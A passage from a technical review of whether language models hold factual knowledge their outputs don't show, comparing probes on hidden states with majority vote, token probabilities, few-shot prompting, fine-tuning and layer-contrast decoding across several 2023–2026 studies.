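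No published study seems to run this control on inserted answers. The closest is *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), which uses pairs of true and false statements made from Wikidata facts about 37 relations. Each false statement uses an answer that is true of someone else, so both answers are database entries and a probe can't tell them apart by their database form. With a million labelled examples, probes on Qwen2.5 models reached an AUROC of 0.82 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.944 at 72 billion.

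Wu and Wei's fitted formula gives an AUROC of about 0.90 for a 7-billion-parameter model with very many labels and about 0.80 with 4,000, the number Gekhman and colleagues used. Under the normal model applied to TruthfulQA earlier, a rough estimate is that a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would rank a correct answer above 230 wrong ones about 7% of the time, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 about 18% of the time.

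The observed 13% is between these two values, so a database-form cue isn't needed to explain it. This is only a plausibility check, because the chance of beating 230 competitors depends heavily on the shape of the score distributions. Also, Wu and Wei's formula describes a probe that reads every token and layer, and somebody else's spouse may be easier to reject than the model's own wrong guess.

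A probe could also pass the control by detecting that two names are associated, without encoding how they are related. Results from Cheang and colleagues suggest that this shortcut could work well for obscure subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama-3-8B's answers were hallucinations with no strong association to the subject, and 1% were hallucinations based on a strong association. For the most viewed subjects, the shares were 34% and 14%, respectively. If nearly all the wrong candidates are unrelated to the subject, any sign of a link will identify the gold answer.

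Testing for this would require inserting wrong answers that are linked to the subject in another way, such as a sibling or frequent co-star when the question asks for the spouse. If the probe ranked these people first about as often as spouses, that would still show that the model encodes something it doesn't write, but it would be an association rather than the fact in question.

### Aliases and mistakes by the judge

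The claim that a model never wrote a correct answer depends on the judge recognising every correct answer. The hand-graded sample doesn't rule out an error rate of 0.55%, and at that rate the judge would miss more than one correct answer per question on average.

The actual rate is surely lower, but missed aliases are more likely on questions where the model has some access to the fact. These may include many of the questions behind the 7.2%.

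The judge's mistakes can also make the 7.2% figure too low. If the judge misses an alias of the gold answer, that alias stays in the pool as a "wrong" candidate, and the question counts only if the gold answer outranks it. A probe that detects correctness should score both names similarly, so a missed alias would often keep a question out of the 7.2%. Accepting a wrong answer also lowers the figure, because the question no longer counts as having no correct sample.

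It's hard to say which effect is larger. The 7.2% is only about 120 questions per model, so a person could find out by reading the most frequent "wrong" answers to each one and looking for unrecognised aliases.

### Recognition without production in other studies

Several recent studies find, without using a probe, that models recognise facts they don't produce. Their tests are easier to pass than the insertion test, but some of the studies cover much larger models.

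In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model encodes a fact, they gave the model the article's text up to the answer and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. They counted a model as knowing the fact if it could also answer four questions without that text. Two asked for the second entity in the original statement, and the other two were reversed and asked for the first.

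The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% when they answered without a reasoning step. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each test would appear to encode 99% of the facts and fail to recall 28%, even though the tests were equally hard. The real effect is smaller because results on related questions aren't independent, but the 26 to 34% still isn't the failure rate for a single question. On questions in the original direction alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded.

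The reversed questions provide cleaner evidence. GPT-5's recall fell to 74% on them, and all but one of the other models also did worse than on direct questions. In multiple-choice form, however, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could therefore often pick out an answer they didn't produce. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge in general may consist of facts whose recall depends on context. One way to check this for the answers the probe ranked first would be to give the models in the insertion test the relevant Wikipedia text.

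In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) used invented facts to control what the models had learned. They fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of 150 such facts, including the cure for a fictional disease. They tested whether each model could state the answer (generation) and whether it could confirm the answer and reject a false alternative (verification). In every model, verification improved before generation, and at some stages it was well above chance while generation was still near zero. More training usually closed the gap. When they later trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, but verification declined more slowly.

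This could explain why a probe recognises some answers that the model never writes. The model may have seen these facts often enough to recognise them but too rarely to produce them. However, recognition was not always reliable in these experiments. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact's answer and continued training, the models switched to writing the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old one as correct.

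GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on the scores of basketball games from 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. This is a much weaker form of recognition than ranking the right answer first in a large pool, because a model that rejects each wrong answer 88% of the time would still accept about 28 out of 230 wrong candidates.

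Fine-tuning on one domain can also harm recall more than recognition. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that such training reduced exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA from 65.0% to 44.0%, while multiple-choice scores on MMLU and MedMCQA, a medical benchmark, held steady or improved slightly. The comparison is indirect because the benchmarks test different facts.

Reasoning before answering can make a model much more likely to write answers that it otherwise almost never writes. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, sampled up to 100 answers per question from Qwen3-32B and two Gemini 2.5 models, with reasoning on and off. Their questions included 1,000 from EntityQuestions, on four relations chosen by the same criteria as in *Inside-Out*. Reasoning raised coverage for every model and dataset. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, it nearly doubled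 Qwen3-32B's coverage at larger sample counts.

To find out why, they extracted the related facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash had mentioned while reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. When they added only the remaining facts to the prompt and switched reasoning off, the model regained most of the improvement. A few related facts can therefore make a correct answer much more likely, even if it was very unlikely after the question alone. The study didn't use a probe, so it's unknown whether reasoning brings out the same answers a probe would have ranked first.

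## Choosing the final answer with a probe

If a probe ranks answers better than the model's output does, it can choose which answer to return. The system samples *n* answers to a question, then runs the question with each answer through the model again. The probe scores the resulting hidden states, and the system returns the answer with the highest score.

This works for the Volvo B58 question, where "Volvo" was the only correct answer among Gemma's samples. Majority vote and P(a|q) would both return "BMW", and P(True) would return "BMW Group", but the probe would return "Volvo".

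### Coverage and selection rate

A system of this kind can fail because no sample is correct or because the probe prefers a wrong one. Its accuracy is the product of two shares:

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times S$$

*C* is coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, and *S* is the selection rate, the share of those questions that the system answers correctly.

Drawing more samples raises *C* but tends to lower *S*, because each new wrong answer could outrank the correct one. Under the normal model used earlier for TruthfulQA, a score that orders 80% of pairs correctly would rank a correct answer above three wrong ones 61% of the time, above ten 38% of the time, and above thirty 22% of the time.

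Coverage also includes lucky guesses. An answer with a 0.1% probability has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so a model that guesses widely will cover some questions without encoding anything about the answer. On a four-option question, 64 random guesses would almost always include the right option. Even a good selector may be unable to identify these correct answers.

### A thousand samples per question

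Gekhman and colleagues applied several ways of choosing an answer to the questions and samples described earlier. The last column of this table is the mean accuracy divided by the coverage in that condition.

| Answer returned | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mean | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% | 47.9% |
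| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% | 49.7% |
| Highest P(a\|q) | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% | 50.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% | 53.5% |
| Highest probe score, gold answer inserted | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Perfect selection | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% | 100% |

(Greedy decoding doesn't choose from the samples, but a correct greedy answer is almost certain to be among them, so its selection rate is comparable.)

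Perfect selection would raise accuracy 23.1 points above greedy decoding, and selection with the probe raises it 2.5 points, about 11% of that gain. Choosing the answer with the highest P(a|q) already adds 1.1 points, so access to hidden states accounts for at most 1.4 points here. Of every 100 questions, the probe selects a correct answer on about 24 and a wrong one on about 21 where a correct sample was available. The remaining 56 have no correct sample (the counts sum to 101 because of rounding).

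Majority vote and P(a|q) do about equally well because they are nearly the same rule. An answer's share of 1,000 samples estimates the probability that the model writes it. The probe's advantage over both therefore comes from questions where it correctly chooses a less frequent answer.

The probe chose the right answer to about 32 more questions than P(a|q) did for Llama, 34 more for Mistral and 9 more for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues found that the probe's improvement over greedy decoding was statistically significant for all three models, but they don't report the same test against P(a|q). For Gemma, a lead of 9 questions in about 1,700 could easily be chance.

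It is also unclear whether these results include the roughly 8% of questions on which every sample was correct, which Gekhman and colleagues dropped from the ranking experiment. Every selection rule gets these questions right. If the table leaves them out, adding them back would raise the accuracy of greedy decoding to about 27.5% and that of the probe to about 29.8%, reducing the relative gain from 12% to about 8%.

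When the gold answer is in every pool, coverage is 100%, so the selection rate equals the accuracy, 32.0%. This is lower than the 53.5% selection rate for sampled answers because the pools include questions the model never answered correctly, and the probe rarely succeeds on those. Even if better sampling put a correct answer in every pool, this probe would still choose a wrong answer on about two thirds of the questions.

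### Why Gemma gains least

Gemma has the largest gap in K, but choosing answers with the probe improves its accuracy by only 1.0 point over greedy decoding, a relative gain of 4.4%. Llama, which has the smallest gap, gains 3.3 points, or 14.9%, and Mistral gains 3.2 points, or 17.0%. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

This is partly because the two measurements use different baselines. The gap in K is how much the probe outperforms P(True), while the gain in accuracy is how much it outperforms greedy decoding. Gemma's poor P(True) scores widen the gap in K but don't affect the answers produced by greedy decoding.

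K also rises with improvements below first place, which don't affect selection, and it includes the inserted gold answers, which a real system couldn't return.

Gemma's samples also seem harder to choose from. On questions with at least one correct sample, the average share of correct samples is 37% for Llama, 32% for Mistral and 23% for Gemma, calculated by dividing a random sample's accuracy by coverage. Gemma has the highest coverage, but more of it comes from answers that the model rarely writes, and some of these are probably guesses. Gekhman and colleagues also suggest guessing as one reason the probe misses so many correct samples.

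Rare correct answers can't fully explain Gemma's result, because Gemma also does worst when every pool contains the gold answer, with a selection rate of 27.6% compared with about 34% for the other two models. Either Gemma's probe is worse at ranking the right answer first, or its pools contain more wrong answers that are hard to reject.

The comparison does not include P(True), which was the best external score in every ranking test. If P(True) chose answers nearly as well as the probe, a system could get most of the gain by asking the model whether each sampled answer is true, without hidden states or training labels. This seems most likely for Llama, where the two scores rank answers almost equally well.

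### Thirty samples on trivia, pronouns and arithmetic

Orgad and colleagues ran an earlier version of this experiment with 30 samples per question at temperature 1. They chose 30 because coverage on trivia questions levelled off around that number. Another model located the exact answer in each response, and the probe read the answer's last token, which was the best position in their comparison of tokens.

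They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, on arithmetic word problems (Math) and on Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. These are the accuracies over all questions:

| Task | Model | Greedy | Random sample | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral, base | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% |
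| TriviaQA | Llama, base | 66% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral, instruct | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | Llama, instruct | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Math | Mistral, base | 25% | 36% | 49% | 60% |
| Math | Llama, base | 30% | 47% | 62% | 70% |
| Math | Mistral, instruct | 55% | 52% | 57% | 70% |
| Math | Llama, instruct | 89% | 87% | 91% | 91% |
| Winobias | Mistral, base | 69% | 58% | 62% | 83% |
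| Winobias | Llama, base | 73% | 61% | 66% | 84% |
| Winobias | Mistral, instruct | 77% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| Winobias | Llama, instruct | 75% | 74% | 76% | 83% |

On TriviaQA, the only one of the three that tests factual recall, the probe beats greedy decoding by an average of about 3 points and majority vote by less than 1. It beats majority vote on both instruction-tuned models, ties with it on base Llama and loses to it on base Mistral, where it is also slightly worse than greedy decoding. In the main text, Orgad and colleagues present the results for instruction-tuned Mistral, which has the largest gain on TriviaQA, and describe the results for the other models as similar.

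The probe's average lead over majority vote is much larger on the other tasks, at 8 points on Math and 12 on Winobias. Greedy decoding would be a misleading baseline for Math because the base models' greedy answers are right less often than their random samples, by 11 points for Mistral and 17 for Llama. Something other than the choice between answers seems to be lowering the greedy scores. The probe beats greedy decoding by 35 points on Mistral and 40 on Llama, but it beats majority vote by 11 and 8.

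Winobias has a similar problem in reverse, because majority vote does worse than greedy decoding on the base models. The probe still beats greedy decoding by 14 points on base Mistral and 11 on base Llama. But a pronoun has few possible referents, and the probe trains on labelled Winobias examples, so it may partly learn to do the task instead of reading an answer the model had already computed.

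On trivia questions, most of the gain comes from questions where the model has no preference for the correct answer. Orgad and colleagues therefore describe selection as a diagnostic tool and don't propose it as a way to reduce errors.

### A near tie with majority vote

A more recent test on factual questions found that choosing answers with a probe had almost no advantage over majority vote. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B and the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3, both reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They sampled ten responses to each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, Natural Questions and SimpleQA-Verified, and also ran a test with 32 samples.

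In both tests, the answer with the highest probe score was right about as often as the majority answer, and both accuracies were far below coverage. For Qwen, the probe's choice was right 40.5% of the time on average across the four datasets, compared with 37.6% for a single sample. For Ministral, the figures were about 35% and 33%.

When Xi and colleagues pooled responses from all questions, the same probe was good at predicting which were correct, with an AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen on EntityQuestions. But among responses to the same question, the average AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than ranking answers by how often the model wrote them. The probe therefore mostly distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

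The training data probably contributed to this. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on one greedy response to each of about 10,000 TriviaQA questions, without the paired answers that Gekhman and colleagues used to keep their probe from learning which questions are easy. Orgad and colleagues also trained on one greedy response per question, and they too found only a small average lead over majority vote on TriviaQA.

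The probes also read different tokens. Xi and colleagues used the last token before the answer, where the hidden state can reflect the answer only if the chain of thought has already produced it. They compared seven positions and chose this one because it was consistently close to the best, but they wanted a reliable estimate of confidence, not the best way to separate answers to the same question.

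Scoring every response separately may also make the probe more likely to choose the most common answer. If 20 of 32 responses give the same answer, each of the 20 has its own chain of thought and its own score, so that answer has 20 chances to get the highest score. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, each distinct answer gets one score, no matter how often the model writes it.

A probe's score can be combined with voting. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to state the probe's estimates as its own confidence, then weighted each vote by that confidence. With 16 samples on TriviaQA, weighted voting beat choosing the most confident response by 1.3 points. It scored 0.5 points higher than ordinary majority voting, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 1.0, so the confidence scores may not have improved the vote.

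### Selectors that see only the surface

Besides majority vote, another low-compute alternative to a probe is a selector that uses surface features. In the logic experiment described earlier, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that such a selector did as well as the probe, mainly because it could avoid malformed answers. A second test in that study removed this shortcut by resampling until all four answers to every question were parseable.

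On the 32 questions that had both correct and wrong answers, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, compared with 20.7 expected by chance. The probe's lead of 3 questions, or 9 percentage points, has a confidence interval from −6 to 25 points, so the test is too small to show whether hidden states helped.

This result comes from synthetic logic questions and a 2.6-billion-parameter model of an unusual design, so it is weak evidence about how well surface features would work on factual questions. Short factual answers have fewer surface differences, since most candidates are names. But none of the three studies of factual questions reports a selector based on features like length or format, so such features could account for part of the probe's small advantage.

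The looped-model study also tested whether a probe could decide when not to answer. When the system answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, its accuracy was 92.6% using both hidden states and surface features, and 88.4% using surface features alone. A probe that can distinguish between questions is useful for this purpose even if it doesn't help to choose between answers. However, a probe that read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning gave no measurable improvement over a baseline that included agreement between finished samples.

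### Sixty-four candidates on reasoning tasks

The clearest advantage over majority vote is in competition mathematics. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each problem from three reasoning models. To score a solution without fitting a classifier, they subtracted the hidden states at the start of its chain of thought from those at the end, at every layer. They then ranked solutions by how close this difference was to the average difference for 10,000 correct solutions to other problems.

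The final answer is either the top-ranked solution's answer or the majority answer among the 16 top-ranked solutions. The test problems come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Test | Majority of 64 | Top-ranked solution | Majority of top 16 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
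| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | GPQA | 44.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% | 83.8% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2025 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Polaris-4B | GPQA | 56.6% | 52.5% | 59.6% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
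| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA | 61.1% | 56.6% | 62.6% | 94.9% |

Liang and colleagues highlight the rise from 56.7% to 70.0% in the first row, which is 21 correct answers instead of 17 on a test of 30 problems. This rise is the largest of the nine differences and comes from voting among the top 16, which combines hidden states with agreement between samples.

Returning the top-ranked solution is closer to what the factual studies did, but it improves on majority vote much less than voting among the top 16 does. The top-ranked solution beats majority vote in four of the nine cases, ties in two and does worse in three, with an average lead of less than 1 point. Voting among the top 16 beats majority vote in seven cases and ties in two, with an average lead of almost 4 points.

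Filtering solutions before a vote can help. Suppose 25 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer and 18 give the correct one, so the wrong answer wins a majority vote. If the 16 top-ranked solutions include 8 of the correct ones and 5 with the common wrong answer, the correct answer wins a vote among those 16. The ranking only has to favour correct solutions on average, so a single wrong solution in first place does no harm.

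Scoring solutions by hidden states didn't always work better than scoring them by token probabilities, either. Liang and colleagues compared their method with DeepConf, which uses token probabilities. On the two smaller models, voting among their method's top 16 solutions beat DeepConf in five of six tests, by up to 13 points, and tied in the sixth. On DeepSeek-8B, the two methods tied on both AIME tests and were half a point apart on GPQA.

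Choosing answers with a probe seems to work better on mathematics than on facts. One possible reason is that a long solution can go wrong in ways that affect the final hidden states, such as an unresolved contradiction or a failed check, whereas a wrong name may come from the same kind of recall as a correct one and be hard to distinguish from it. This would fit the results of Orgad and colleagues, whose probe gained more over majority vote on arithmetic than on trivia.

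*CLUE* provides some further evidence for this. On AIME, the method labelled 78 to 85% of solutions correctly. On a broader set of questions from subjects such as law, physics and the humanities, it labelled only 60.4% correctly for Nemotron and 59.2% for Polaris, even with averages computed from the same kind of questions. The larger class seems to contain about 68% of Nemotron's solutions and 56% of Polaris's, so giving every solution the more common label would have done better for Nemotron and only slightly worse for Polaris. Liang and colleagues take the method's scores as evidence that it works beyond mathematics because they beat GPT-4o acting as a judge.

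The training method may matter as well as the task. Liang and colleagues found that their ranking worked well for two models trained by reinforcement learning, but barely matched majority vote, or did worse, for two models trained to imitate worked solutions. They suggest that reinforcement learning separates correct from incorrect reasoning more clearly because it penalises failures. The models also differ in other ways, so testing this explanation would require varying only the training method. The factual test by Xi and colleagues included reasoning models, and its results show that a probe isn't always a good selector for such models.

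Surface features could also explain part of the mathematical result. A solution that rambles or runs out of space is more likely to be wrong, so a selector could identify such solutions by length alone. Liang and colleagues don't include a length-based selector among their baselines, and the looped-model study shows how strong such a baseline can be.

### Costs

Sampling takes the most compute. Gekhman and colleagues generated 1,000 answers per question to gain 2.5 points over greedy decoding. Their answers were only a few words long, but 64 chains of thought for one problem could take up to about 4 million tokens at the 64,000-token limit that *CLUE* used for its longest generations. Majority vote needs the same samples, so the probe itself adds only its lead over majority vote, which was 1.7 points in the experiment with 1,000 samples.

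A system could save some of this by abandoning unpromising samples early. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested this on 180 difficult logic questions. The system started six answers, kept the two with the highest probe scores after 80 tokens, and then chose between them. The final answer was right on 45.6% of questions, compared with 40.6% when the system finished three answers and the same probe chose one. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 12.2 points, and the early selection used slightly more tokens, so it isn't clear that stopping early saves anything.

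A probe also requires access to the model's weights, or at least its hidden states, which providers of commercial models don't normally offer. Majority vote needs only the generated text. The fine-tuning method of Xi and colleagues removes the need for hidden states when using the model, but someone with access to the weights must first build the probe and fine-tune the model.

Finally, every new model needs its own labelled training answers. Gekhman and colleagues used 4,000 labelled answers but had to sample and grade far more to find them. Xi and colleagues used about 10,000 labelled responses, and Liang and colleagues used 20,000. A new kind of question may also require new labels, since probes often transfer poorly between tasks. Someone with both the labels and the model's weights could also use the same examples to fine-tune the model to write better answers directly, without sampling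 hundreds of answers to every question.

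## How much of the gap stronger prompts, fine-tuning and decoding remove

Most comparisons between probes and outputs favour the probe, because it learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled answers while the output often comes from a single untuned prompt. Using the same labels to tune the model's outputs might close some of the gap.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would have to meet four conditions:

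- The output gets the same labelled examples as the probe, whether researchers put them in the prompt, set a cut-off with them or fine-tune the model on them.
- Both methods score the same candidate answers.
- Both do the same task, so that nobody subtracts an accuracy at writing answers from an accuracy at labelling them.
- Researchers try several prompts on held-out questions and keep the best, just as they try every layer for the probe.

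The ranking experiment by Gekhman and colleagues meets the conditions on candidates and task, but only the probe had labelled answers to learn from.

The probe's labels are the hardest part to equalise because a prompt has room for a limited number of examples and fine-tuning changes the model under study. Researchers could use little compute to fit a small classifier on the probe's 4,000 training answers, with P(a|q), its length-normalised version and P(True) as inputs. This would still give an external score because it uses only output probabilities. If the classifier ranked answers nearly as well as the probe, most of the gap would come from how researchers interpret the output, not from information missing from it.

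### Adding examples to the prompt

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. Li and colleagues compared it with steering and fine-tuning for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. Their baseline prompt already had six general examples, but the few-shot prompt used questions from the benchmark itself. The model's context length limited the few-shot prompt to 5% of the benchmark, about 41 questions, so they used the same share for steering and fine-tuning.

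| Method | True and informative | Truthful | Multiple choice (MC1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| Steering | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompt and steering | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

The few-shot prompt raised the share of true and informative answers by 19 points, and steering raised it by 13. About half the answers were truthful with either method, but roughly one in nine steered answers was uninformative, while nearly all the few-shot answers were informative. Adding steering to the few-shot prompt gained only another 1.9 points, so the two methods seem to fix mostly the same problem. The few-shot prompt alone, which doesn't require access to hidden states, gave nearly all of the combined improvement.

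How much of the gap few-shot prompting removes depends on how the gap is measured. On TruthfulQA, the probe labelled 83.3% of answers correctly. Subtracting the share of written answers that were truthful gives a gap of 51.7 points for the baseline and 33.8 for the few-shot prompt, but this compares labelling answers with writing them. On the multiple-choice task, MC1, the few-shot prompt raised the output's accuracy by 6.8 points, which would reduce the estimated like-for-like gap from about 50 points to about 42.

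Prompting could probably remove more of the gap than this. The few-shot prompt covered only 41 questions, while the probe learned from about 4,700 labelled answers. Newer models accept much longer prompts. But the examples may have taught the model the style of TruthfulQA's true answers, many of which open with "no" or "nothing happens". Probes trained on this benchmark can also rely on that style.

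Steering had larger effects on two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, raising the share of true and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna. But Li and colleagues used half the benchmark to find the steering directions, ten times as many questions as in the few-shot comparison, and they report no few-shot results for either model. Vicuna's 51.5% without steering is higher than LLaMA-7B's few-shot result, so general instruction tuning can improve the output as much as examples from the benchmark do.

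### Writing an answer and verifying one

P(a|q) and P(True) are both outputs, one for writing an answer and one for judging it. Since P(True) was always the best external score in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the probe's lead over P(a|q) has two parts:

$$K_{\text{probe}} - K_{P(a \mid q)} = \left(K_{\text{probe}} - K_{P(\text{True})}\right) + \left(K_{P(\text{True})} - K_{P(a \mid q)}\right)$$

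For the Volvo B58 question, the ranking measure K was 8/8 for the probe, 5/8 for P(True) and 3/8 for P(a|q). Switching from P(a|q), the probability that the model writes an answer, to P(True), which has the model verify the answer, raised K by 2/8. Only the probe's further gain of 3/8 needed hidden states.

Llama's P(True) comes fairly close to the probe, so anybody can recover much of what Llama fails to write by showing it a candidate answer and asking whether it is correct. Calling this part of the gap hidden is therefore misleading, although this method helps only if somebody supplies the right candidate.

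A model can use more information when it verifies an answer than when it writes one. To write "Volvo Buses", it has to make the first token likely from the question alone, but when it verifies that answer, it can also process the name and anything it associates with the company. The probe has the same advantage because its input is a hidden state computed after the same text, so P(True) is a fairer comparison for the probe than greedy decoding is.

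There is also a difficulty with the definition of hidden knowledge, which requires an internal score to beat every possible external one. After reading a question and an answer, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final normalised hidden state *h* by a matrix *W*. Llama-3 has about 128,000 tokens and only 4,096 entries in *h*, so the logits *z* normally determine *h* completely:

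$$z = Wh, \qquad \theta \cdot h = \theta^\top W^{+} z$$

Here $W^{+}$ is the matrix that recovers *h* from *z*. (Probabilities fix the logits only up to a shared constant, but *h* can normally still be recovered.) Any linear probe on this final hidden state is therefore a weighted sum of logits, and so an external score. The probe's K dropped only slightly in the last layers, so under a literal reading of the definition, very little knowledge could count as hidden. The experiment makes more sense as a comparison between the probe and the few external scores that people use.

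A small part of the output can contain much of this information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object and trained probes on the logits for the first word of the reply. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected factors that affect the answer, such as noise in the image. Probes given more of the top logits could also identify the object's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned. The probes tested for information from an image rather than recalled facts, but researchers could run the same test on the logits that follow a P(True) prompt.

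### Fine-tuning the model on the same labels

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs and compared its output with a probe on the original model. They report the differences between the two, from which the last column follows:

| Dataset | Original output | Probe on original model | Fine-tuned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 85.7% |
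| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 67.5% |

The fine-tuned output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ, where no method did much better than always answering "yes". The probe's 12.4-point lead on CREAK was therefore due more to the chance-level baseline than to limits on what the model could output.

This doesn't mean that the original output already contained what the probe found. Fine-tuning can change any of the model's 1.5 billion weights, so it may teach the model new facts as well as a better way to use old ones. A linear probe has fewer than two thousand weights here and doesn't change the model. Liu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned output only with a probe on the original model. If a probe on the fine-tuned model were again several points more accurate than the output, the gap would remain even though both methods had improved.

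Researchers could match a linear probe more closely by training a single input vector, placing it before the question and leaving the model's weights unchanged. They could train this vector on the same labels as the probe, and it would have about as many entries as the probe has weights.

### Correct answers among the likely tokens

A correct answer that a model doesn't write can still show up in its output probabilities. Tao and colleagues, in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for such answers in nine open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on questions about general facts (DBpedia), films (IMDB) and books (GoodReads). Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of the *k* most probable tokens matches the correct answer. On questions about the most popular DBpedia entities, Llama-3-8B answered 9.8% correctly, but its Hits@5 was 48.3% and its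 Hits@100 was 90.5%. (The paper's main text gives a Hits@5 of 57.9% for DBpedia, which is higher than any of the values in its appendix.)

These figures overstate how often the model is close to the right answer, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer. "Mar" matches "Martin Scorsese" even if the model was about to write "Mary Shelley". If an unrelated token had a 2% chance of matching, five tokens would include a match on 10% of questions and a hundred tokens on 87%. Chance matches therefore probably contribute a lot to Hits@100. Hits@100 hardly differs between the most and least popular DBpedia entities (90.5% and 87.1%), although accuracy falls from 9.8% to 5.1%. Tao and colleagues interpret the stable values as a sign that the models retain rare facts but fail to express them. Chance matches could also explain the stability, and a test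 with answers taken from other questions would distinguish between the two explanations.

Tao and colleagues' experiment on the word "unsure" is more convincing because it grades complete answers. The prompt told the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and one of its two examples gave that answer. Whenever a model replied "unsure", they removed that word, empty strings and similar tokens from the candidates. They then added the most probable remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue.

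| Model | DBpedia, popular entities | With "unsure" removed | IMDB, popular entities | With "unsure" removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8% | 13.6% | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.2% | 23.0% | 19.1% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.9% | 9.3% | 7.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 16.7% | 20.5% | 20.5% |

With the filter, accuracy on the popular DBpedia entities rose by an average of 4.5 points across all nine models. For Llama-3-70B it doubled, so a prompt that lets a model answer "unsure" can hide half of the correct answers it would otherwise give. But most of the uninformative replies did not hide a correct answer. More than half of Llama-3-8B's replies on DBpedia were "unsure" or otherwise uninformative, and removing that option raised accuracy by 3.8 points, so fewer than 8% of those replies became correct answers. Tao and colleagues present the filter as a way to analyse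 models and don't recommend using it in practice.

The same effect may have inflated some of the gains from choosing answers with a probe. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the probe improved on greedy decoding more for Llama and Mistral, whose prompt allowed the answer "None", than for Gemma, whose prompt didn't. A greedy answer of "None" presumably counted as wrong, while the probe could still pick a name from the samples. Repeating greedy decoding with "None" blocked would show how much of the gain this explains.

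Other methods change how the model picks each token. DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known example of layer-contrast decoding. It converts an intermediate layer's hidden state into token probabilities, does the same for the last layer, and prefers tokens whose probability rises most between the two:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_{\text{last}}(x) - \log p_{\text{middle}}(x)$$

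DoLa is based on the idea that later layers contribute more of the factual information, so subtracting an earlier layer's prediction from the last layer's should weaken answers that are merely plausible. It needs no labels, but it does use hidden states, so an improvement from DoLa would be evidence that the model encodes more than its normal output reveals, not that a better reading of the output closes the gap. DoLa also considers only tokens that are already fairly likely in the last layer's prediction, so it can't recover an answer whose first token is very improbable.

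### Reasoning before answering

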